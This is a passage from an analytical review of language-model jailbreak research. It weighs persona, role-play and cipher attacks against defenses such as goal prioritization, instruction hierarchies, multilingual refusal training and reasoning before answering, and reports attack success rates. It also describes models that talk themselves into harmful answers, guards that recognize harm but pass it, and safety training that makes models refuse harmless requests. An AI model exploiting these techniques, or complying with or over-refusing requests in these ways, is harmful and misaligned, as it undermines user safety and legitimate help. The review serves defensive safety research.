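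The fall in the refusal rate to 1.6% overstates how much the persona specifically suppressed refusal, because 56.2% of replies were incoherent and a model that can't write coherent text can't write a refusal either. The rise in compliance, from about three to about 132 of 313 requests, is better evidence and still a very large effect.

The compliant persona direction might also be little more than the reverse of the refusal direction. Their cosine similarity in Llama was −0.18, so they were mostly unrelated, but a strong push along the persona direction would still reduce the refusal signal somewhat. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar but weaker. Refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9% and returned to 67.1% when the researchers removed the persona direction at layer 20. About a quarter of Qwen's replies were incoherent even before any intervention.

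### The default assistant and role-play prompts

A model can become more compliant without leaving its usual character. Lu and colleagues studied that character in January 2026 by computing an "Assistant Axis" for each of three models. They recorded the model's average activations in each of hundreds of roles, then subtracted the average across roles from its activations when behaving normally. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were near the assistant end of the axis, while ghost, bard and hermit were near the other end.

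Pushing a model away from the assistant end of the axis made it more willing to take on other identities, and moving it along the axis also changed how often persona jailbreaks succeeded. Keeping activations within their normal range on this axis reduced harmful replies without degrading the model's abilities. In Gemma 2, the only one of the three models with a public base model, roles varied in nearly the same ways before instruction tuning. Pretraining therefore seems to supply many of the characters that a persona prompt can call up, as the competing-objectives explanation suggests.

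The compliant persona direction in the June study had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the Assistant Axis in Llama, so leaving the assistant character and becoming a more compliant assistant seem to be different changes. Lu and colleagues found that researchers, debuggers and lawyers were all close to the assistant end of the axis. The expert persona in a cipher prompt resembles these professional roles. If it is also close to the assistant end, the role would not move the model far from its normal character, and the format rule or the demonstrations would be more likely causes of any failure. This is only a prediction, because none of these studies measured a cipher expert.

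In September 2026, Bosco and Srinivasan reported how two corrections affected the success of actual role-play prompts against Falcon-Mamba. One strengthened the refusal direction, and the other weakened the direction that the role-play wording added to a request.

| Correction | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Refusal strengthened | 38.0% |
| Persona weakened | 79.5% |
| Both | 17.5% |

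Weakening the persona did almost nothing by itself, but it roughly halved the remaining attack success once refusal was stronger. If the effects had added in log-odds, as in the earlier toy model, the combination would have left attack success at about 35%. The observed 17.5% is low enough to suggest a real interaction, assuming each rate comes from 200 requests, as in the main experiment.

This result makes it harder to accept the June study's account for all personas. If the persona only blocked the expression of an intact refusal, weakening the persona should have restored many refusals, but on Falcon-Mamba it restored hardly any. The correction may have been incomplete, since it acted at a single layer, and Falcon-Mamba works differently from Llama. A role-play prompt may also weaken refusal in ways that a single persona direction does not capture.

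In Bosco and Srinivasan's main experiment, which only strengthened refusal, 169 of 200 replies opened with a refusal or disclaimer, and 28 replies explicitly went on to comply. The researchers suggest that the character, still present in the prompt, pulled the reply back toward the harmful answer. This fits the competing objectives explanation and Qi and colleagues' finding that refusal training acts mostly on the opening of a reply.

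The effect of the combined correction varied by model and prompt. On Mistral-7B, it lowered role-play success only from 86.0% to 51.0%. Against a different persona prompt, it lowered success from 97.0% to 5.0%, while strengthening refusal alone lowered it only to 77.0%. The combined correction did not work on RWKV-6 or Zamba2, which have different architectures. The finding that both corrections are needed therefore applies to particular models and prompts, not to role-play in general.

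### What researchers have measured on encoded text

The studies above leave open whether a model recognizes harm in text that it has to decode. Zhang, Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from Llama-3-8B. They disguised harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them in the same way, either as code or as a puzzle from which the model had to reconstruct the request. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the activations at the last token of the prompt. The classifiers were nearly perfect on plain requests but only about 80% accurate on disguised ones.

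This result may be compatible with Chua and colleagues' finding that requests in code produced almost no harm signal. Their directions came from plain text, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained their classifiers on the disguised prompts. The model may have kept information about the harm in a different form that the usual refusal mechanism does not respond to. That would be a generalization gap, but not a complete failure of recognition. The classifiers might also have picked up differences in wording between the harmful requests and their rewrites, so the 80% is not a direct measure of recognition.

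Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested real ciphers, but measured only the model's behavior. They trained Llama-3-8B to move its activations toward those of safe replies, using examples that apparently contained no ciphers. Attack success for a set of cipher prompts fell from 16.54% to zero. The training carried over to these prompts, but the study didn't test harmless requests in the same ciphers, so the result doesn't show that the model recognized the harm better.

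*Unread or Unenforced?* (September 2026) provides the most direct internal measurements. It tested 19 encodings on Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, content guards that classify prompts as safe or unsafe before a chat model answers. For each guard, it trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in plain text, then applied the probe without retraining to the same guard's activations on encoded requests. It compared the probe's result with the guard's verdict to see whether a harmful request was recognized and blocked, recognized but passed, or passed without any sign of recognition.

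Much of the apparent recognition was false. With an ordinary significance test, the probe seemed to work on 17 of the 19 encodings for one guard and 12 for the other. But the harmful and harmless requests differed in length, and encoding preserved that difference, so the probe could tell them apart by length alone. Controlling for length reduced the counts to six and seven, respectively. The researchers then required the probe to do clearly better than it did on encodings that the guard's underlying model could not decode, which left four for each guard. In their initial analysis, the largest apparent case of a guard recognizing harm without blocking it involved one of these undecodable ciphers.

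The probe could also succeed by memorizing individual requests from its plain-text training. When the researchers tested it only on new requests, just one encoding, which inserted invisible characters into ordinary text, still showed clear recognition without blocking in both guards. Out of 100 harmful requests, one guard recognized but passed eight, and the other seven. Without the restriction to new requests, the figures would have been 17 and 23.

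For real ciphers, neither guard blocked more than two of 100 requests, and the probe could not establish whether they recognized the harm. The study rightly reports these cases as unmeasured, because a failed probe may mean either that the guard did not decode the text or that it represented the harm in a form that a plain-text probe can't detect. The results are also correlational, since the researchers did not change the activations to see whether the verdicts changed.

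A content guard only has to judge whether content is safe. It doesn't have to stay in character, answer the user or reply in a cipher, so its safety judgment has little to compete with. When a guard recognizes harm but passes the request anyway, the likelier explanation is that its learned response did not carry over to the unusual text. Recognition without refusal in a chat model could have the same cause, so it should not count as proof of competing objectives unless changing the framing also changes the result.

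### Extending the persona evidence to ciphers

Using the persona studies to explain cipher jailbreaks requires two untested assumptions. The first is that a chat model recognizes the harm after it decodes the request. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure harm recognition in chat models reading encoded text but withdrew the analysis. The second is that a rule to reply in cipher suppresses refusal in much the same way as a compliant character does, though the rule and the character could have quite different internal effects.

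Encoded-input jailbreaks are hard to study inside models partly because small open models often can't read Base64. Most internal studies use such models, including Llama-3.1-8B, because researchers can inspect and change their activations. Unicode bold letters would be a better choice for these studies because they weakened refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Tülu-3-8B, and both models could read them.

Researchers could write harmful and harmless requests in plain and bold letters, with and without a format rule, and measure the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal just before the reply. They would need to compute the directions for these signals from different requests to avoid the memory problem that affected the probes. A lower harm signal in bold letters would point to a failure of recognition. If the harm signal stayed strong but the refusal signal was already weak without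 the format rule, the learned refusal would have failed to carry over to bold letters. If the refusal signal weakened only when the rule was added, that would be good evidence for competing objectives.

Strengthening the model's internal signals for harm and refusal could then test the cause. Zhao and colleagues found that strengthening the harm signal made models refuse harmless requests, so the link from recognition to refusal works in plain text. If strengthening it also restored refusals of harmful requests written in bold letters, weak recognition would be the likely problem. If only strengthening the refusal signal restored them, the failure would lie between recognizing the harm and acting on it. Repeating the test with a cipher in a larger open model would show whether the explanation holds when the model has more decoding to do.

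## Testing the explanations through remedies

Remedies can help test the two explanations. Teaching a model to put safety first should work best against attacks that exploit competing objectives, while training it to refuse harmful encoded requests, or decoding them first, should work best against attacks that exploit a gap in how safety training generalizes. A fall in overall attack success can't separate the two explanations, so the most useful studies report results for each type of attack and test the remedy with parts removed.

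### Telling a model to put safety first

Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (2023) that jailbreaks work because ordinary training doesn't teach a model whether helpfulness or safety comes first. For models they could not retrain, they wrote a prompt that ranked safety above helpfulness, included one example of a helpful answer and one of a refusal, and required a short written analysis before each reply. They compared it with a simpler prompt that reminded the model not to produce harmful content but did not rank the two goals.

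The test paired 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions. The table shows the attack success rates for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is long out of date. It has no separate rows for two types of prompt that came from automated search, but the last row includes them.

| Type of prompt | No defense | Reminder | Goal prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One role | 70.6% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
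| Several roles | 20.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Claimed special privileges | 75.8% | 26.7% | 1.7% |
| Format restrictions and harmless-looking wrappers | 36.9% | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| Altered text, including Base64 | 21.2% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Altered text combined with framing | 26.7% | 1.7% | 0% |
| All 50 prompts | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |

A remedy for competing objectives should have worked best against roles and format rules, and worst against altered text. But it reduced successful attacks using altered text from 17 of 80 to one, nearly the same proportional drop as for single roles. Format restrictions were the hardest to defend against. The remedy reduced successful attacks using them from 59 of 160 to 17, while the simple reminder did slightly better, reducing them to ten.

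Zhang, Yang and colleagues say their results confirm their hypothesis about the root cause of jailbreaks, but the results don't establish this, because a remedy for competition can also seem to fix a generalization gap. In the earlier toy model, removing all pressure to comply raises refusal from 31% to 77% even if recognition of harm stays poor.

The result for altered text might still reflect competing objectives. Much of the success of Wei and colleagues' Base64 prompt came from the rule about replying in Base64, and goal prioritization may have weakened that rule. The study pools Base64 with other changes, such as deleting vowels, so it doesn't show how much goal prioritization helped against Base64 alone.

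A remedy might instead make the model refuse more of everything. Adding 3 to the log-odds in the toy model raises refusal from 31% to 90%, whether the original cause was poor recognition or strong pressure. It also raises refusals of a harmless request (h = 0, g = 0.5) from 12% to 73%.

The increase was much smaller for GPT-4, whose refusals on 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 17.2% to 24.0% with goal prioritization. Across the seven models in the study, the average rose from 23.9% to 36.3%, compared with 51.4% for the reminder. If every unsuccessful attack on GPT-4 counts as a refusal, the log-odds of refusing rose by about 3.4 on the jailbreak prompts and by 0.4 on the harmless questions. A uniform push toward refusal can't explain this difference. But the harmless questions came without any jailbreak framing, so the prompt may just have made GPT-4 more likely to refuse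 requests with that framing. Putting harmless questions inside the same 50 prompts would have tested this.

Goal prioritization was less effective in a later test, reported in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It raised refusal rates under persona prompts to only 11–27%, compared with 85–99% for the same requests without a persona.

### Training a model to rank its goals

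Zhang, Yang and colleagues also built the ranking into training. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with two opposite instructions. The target reply was a refusal when the instruction put safety first and a harmful answer when it put helpfulness first. Both kinds of reply began with a short analysis of the request. The researchers reasoned that a model trained only on safety-first examples might learn to refuse while ignoring the ranking. At test time, the prompt always put safety first.

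The training prompts mostly used roles and claims of special privileges, so format restrictions and altered text were largely new to the model. Each cell gives attack success for Llama 2 7B, then for Llama 2 13B.

| Training | Format restrictions | Altered text | All 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 42.5% / 48.8% | 6.3% / 12.5% | 18.7% / 20.3% |
| Ranking without analysis | 53.8% / 48.8% | 7.5% / 11.3% | 15.1% / 14.4% |
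| Analysis, but no helpfulness-first answers to harmful requests | 13.1% / 11.9% | 3.8% / 7.5% | 7.0% / 8.0% |
| Ranking with analysis | 9.4% / 13.1% | 1.3% / 3.8% | 4.6% / 6.6% |

Ranking without the analysis did no better than ordinary refusal training against format restrictions. Results improved when the model also wrote an analysis. Removing the helpfulness-first answers, which were meant to make the model attend to the ranking, worsened the overall results by only 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. The written analysis therefore seems to have mattered more than the ranking, at least for format restrictions. Testing ordinary refusal training with an analysis but no mention of priorities would have settled the question, but the study did not do this.

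The analysis was less clearly useful in the prompt-only version. Removing it on GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the success of attacks using single roles from 2.5% to 25.0%, but attacks using altered text went from two successes in 80 to none. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read Base64 in Wei and colleagues' tests, so these results are weak evidence about whether reasoning helps with encoded requests that a model can read.

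### Ranking instructions by their source

Developers can also rank instructions by who gave them. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict, such as a developer's system message over a user's request. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of this ranking when the resulting behavior conflicts with a higher-priority instruction.

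Ranking instructions by source fits the competing-objectives explanation, but it is limited against encoded prompts. A rule to reply in cipher doesn't contradict a ban on helping with crime. The conflict appears only when the model recognizes that the request concerns a crime, so ranking can't help a model that misses the harm. The role, the format rule and the request also usually arrive together in the user's message, so their source gives no reason to rank one above another.

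Researchers could test the cause using a model trained to rank sources of instructions. They could put the same format rule in the system message for one group of encoded requests and in the user's message for another. If harmful answers were much more common when the rule was in the higher-ranked system message, the rule's authority would matter, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts. If the cause were a generalization gap, there would be little reason to expect a difference, since the encoding and wording would be identical in both groups.

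Models do not rank instructions by priority very reliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes this ranking as a core means of control in deployed systems, but cites evaluations in which proprietary models gave too much weight to the lower-priority request. A model may also improve on these tests without getting better at ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a component that labels parts of the input by privilege mainly changed how readily the model refused, and had less effect on how accurately it resolved conflicts.

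### Extending refusal training to other languages

The direct remedy for a generalization gap is to add refusals of encoded requests to the training data, then test the model on encodings left out of that data. Published experiments of this kind on ciphers are hard to find. The nearest substitute is multilingual training, because translation, like encoding, changes a request's surface form while keeping its meaning.

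Refusal often carries over poorly to new languages, even without any jailbreak framing. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model gave no harmful answers to 200 requests in English but gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern, giving harmful answers more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%).

The researchers then trained smaller models on refusals and harmless answers in many languages. The table gives results before this training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after a further DPO stage like Tülu 3's. The first two measures cover prompts in up to 60 languages, and the last tests grade-school math.

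| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% / 1.7% / 2.0% | 4.5% / 14.1% / 5.3% | 84.0 / 67.9 / 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% / 4.3% / 2.9% | 2.7% / 28.4% / 19.8% | 83.0 / 75.6 / 76.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% / 3.0% / 1.4% | 10.3% / 13.4% / 6.3% | 63.3 / 50.3 / 51.4 |

Refusals improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in those included. Refusal training can therefore extend to surface forms it doesn't cover, so training on some ciphers might protect against others.

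The same kind of training apparently worked differently on the two models. Both refused more harmful requests, but only Llama seems to have become better at telling them apart from harmless ones. If every reply that wasn't harmful counts as a refusal, Olmo's log-odds of refusing rose by about 2.2 on both harmful and harmless requests, as they would under a general push toward refusal. Llama's also rose by about 2.2 on harmful requests, but by only 0.2 on harmless ones.

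Some of the refusals may have been justified, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked requests as harmless. The loss in math may have little to do with refusals. The researchers suspect it came from the quality of the general instruction data they mixed in.

Covering more languages did not protect every model against framing. Apertus v1.5, a newer model that the researchers tested before doing any training of their own, answered only 1.9% of translated requests harmfully, but 24.6% of a sample of requests placed in jailbreak wrappers. With the wrappers, it also refused fewer harmless requests, 8.7% instead of 25.1%. Qwen3.5-27B's harmful answers stayed below 1% with the wrappers, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.5% to 31.1%. The same framing seems to have made Apertus more likely to comply and Qwen more likely to refuse.

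Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, found a related contrast across ten languages and six models. In languages with plentiful training data, models were safer on plain requests but more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. A generalization gap predicts the first result. The second is easier to explain if models follow manipulative instructions better in languages they know well, although the study did not test that explanation.

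A separate detector may carry over to new languages more easily than refusal does. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) trained a detector on examples in 11 languages. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 97.1% on languages outside the training data. But like the content guards discussed earlier, a detector has no competing instructions to follow, so this result doesn't show that a chat model would refuse in the same languages.

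A model has usually seen a great deal of text in a language and can often answer directly in it, but it may need to decode a cipher letter by letter before it can process the request. In a proper test, researchers would train the model to refuse harmful requests in a few encodings it reads well, such as Base64 and ROT13, and include harmless requests in the same encodings. They would then test both kinds of request in other readable encodings, to see whether the model had learned to recognize harm there or just to refuse encoded text.

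Some results suggest that such broad transfer is possible. The training that reduced attack success on Zhang, Liu and colleagues' cipher prompts to zero apparently contained no ciphers. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) trained models on trick questions that test reasoning instead of safety. This made the models more resistant to jailbreaks in most settings and made later safety training more effective, but the models also refused more harmless requests. The paper's theory links the benefit to how much the surface changes in the training questions overlap with those in the test prompts. If that is right, trick questions in ordinary language should protect less against ciphers than against misleading wording.

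### Reasoning before answering

Having a model reason before it answers could fix either failure. The model may restate an encoded request in plain language, and may also decide that a safety rule outranks a format rule.

OpenAI's announcement *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the safety training of o1, a model that reasons at length before replying. In one example, the prompt combined a request encoded in ROT13 with instructions meant to encourage compliance. In its reasoning, the model decoded the request, matched it to a safety policy and considered the instruction to comply, and it then refused.

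OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. It generated examples of reasoning and answers with the relevant safety rules in the prompt. It then removed the rules and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so the model had to learn the rules rather than read them in the prompt. Finally, OpenAI applied reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had access to the rules.

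The o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests, so its resistance didn't come simply from refusing more often. But the two models differed in general ability as well as safety training, and the announcement combines its jailbreak results into a single score. The ROT13 example shows that the method can work on an encoded prompt, but not how often it works or whether it worked because the model decoded the prompt or because it weighed the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks in the test were essentially designed for models that don't reason this way.

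Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, looked more closely at why ordinary refusal training fails on unfamiliar attacks. They describe the problem with a standard result about learning:

test error ≤ training error + distance between training and test inputs + λ

Error is the rate of harmful answers, and λ is the error that the model can't avoid. The distance depends on how the model represents the inputs. In a Llama model trained to refuse, plain harmful requests were clearly separate from helpful ones, but unfamiliar attacks overlapped with the helpful ones. The formula expresses the generalization gap mathematically, but the framing could produce a large distance as easily as an encoding could.

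Wang and colleagues argue that the model nevertheless had enough knowledge to refuse. When they sampled up to 128 replies to each prompt and scored the best one, attack success fell below 10% for Yuan and colleagues' no-cipher prompt. However, this is a very generous test. If a model refused a prompt only 2% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal in 128 tries would be

1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92

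Attack success would then be about 8%, even though nearly every individual reply was harmful. The result shows that the model could refuse, but not that it usually recognized the harm.

Wang and colleagues trained the model to reason about the safety of each request before answering, which they report significantly improved its resistance to unfamiliar attacks. An early version gives better evidence about the cause. The model reflected on its reasoning and gave it a safety score, but did not consistently refuse some attacks. Wang and colleagues inferred that it was not using its own score, so they added a requirement to base the final reply on it. In those cases, the failure occurred between judging the request and acting on that judgment. Chua and colleagues addressed a similar problem inside the model when they tried to couple harm recognition to refusal.

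Reasoning can also make a model less safe. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied models trained to reason on ordinary math, science and code problems. Some reasoned their way into answering harmful requests, for instance by assuming that the user was curious or writing fiction, although they remained aware of safety concerns. The researchers found none of these common justifications in the training data of one model, s1.1. The requests needed no cipher or jailbreak framing. This resembles competing objectives, since the model seems to recognize the harm and then find a reason to help.

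For encoded prompts, the language of the reasoning may matter as much as its content. *All Code, No Thought* tested up to ten models on math problems in 28 ciphers. Accuracy could fall sharply when a model had to reason in a cipher, even if it could accurately translate the cipher into English. Models did well in common ciphers such as ROT13 but struggled with less familiar ones. A rule that keeps the whole exchange in an obscure cipher could therefore impair the model's judgment as well as discourage it from refusing in English. A model that can reason in English before writing its reply would avoid much of this.

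BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes a small project that supports the same conclusion for languages. Translating the reasoning in the training examples, as well as the prompts, improved safety across languages. The article's interpretation is that a model trained to reason about safety in English may not do so equally well in another language.

Researchers could separate the two benefits of reasoning by giving the same model four versions of an encoded prompt. The versions would tell it to answer directly, write out the decoded request first, review its safety rules first, or do both before answering. If decoding alone restored refusals, the model probably lacked the plain-language form of the request. If the model decoded the request correctly but refused only after reviewing its rules, competing objectives would be a more plausible explanation.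 Researchers would also need to check that the decoding was accurate and test harmless requests in all four conditions. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) reports that reasoning models remained vulnerable to more complex encodings, so the test should cover difficult ciphers as well as common ones.

### What developers' safety results can show

Developers publish safety results for finished models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's o1 system card describes the o1 family as the company's most robust models up to that point, with substantial gains on its hardest jailbreak tests. It also says that further training after a near-final version made the model better at following formats and instructions. External testers tested the near-final version, while OpenAI ran its own safety evaluations on a later one.

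OpenAI considered the changes incremental and judged that the earlier results still applied. That may have been right, but better format following could make a format rule in a jailbreak more effective. If competing objectives are a major cause of such jailbreaks, testers should repeat their attacks after format following improves, even if the safety training hasn't changed.

Separate results for encoded and role-play attacks would be more useful than an overall score, but they would not establish a cause. Suppose a developer reported harmful answers to 1% of encoded requests and 5% of role-play requests. The encoded rate might be low because refusal training covers ciphers, the model misreads them, or a separate classifier blocks them. The role-play rate might be higher because the characters put more pressure on the model to comply or because the testers tried more characters.

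A developer could make these figures much more informative by adding the controls described earlier: a scaffold condition, a version with minimal framing, a decoding check and matched harmless requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that the usual tests of excessive refusal contain only ordinary text. Without the harmless requests, a new defense could therefore stop a model from answering any encoded question and still show no loss.
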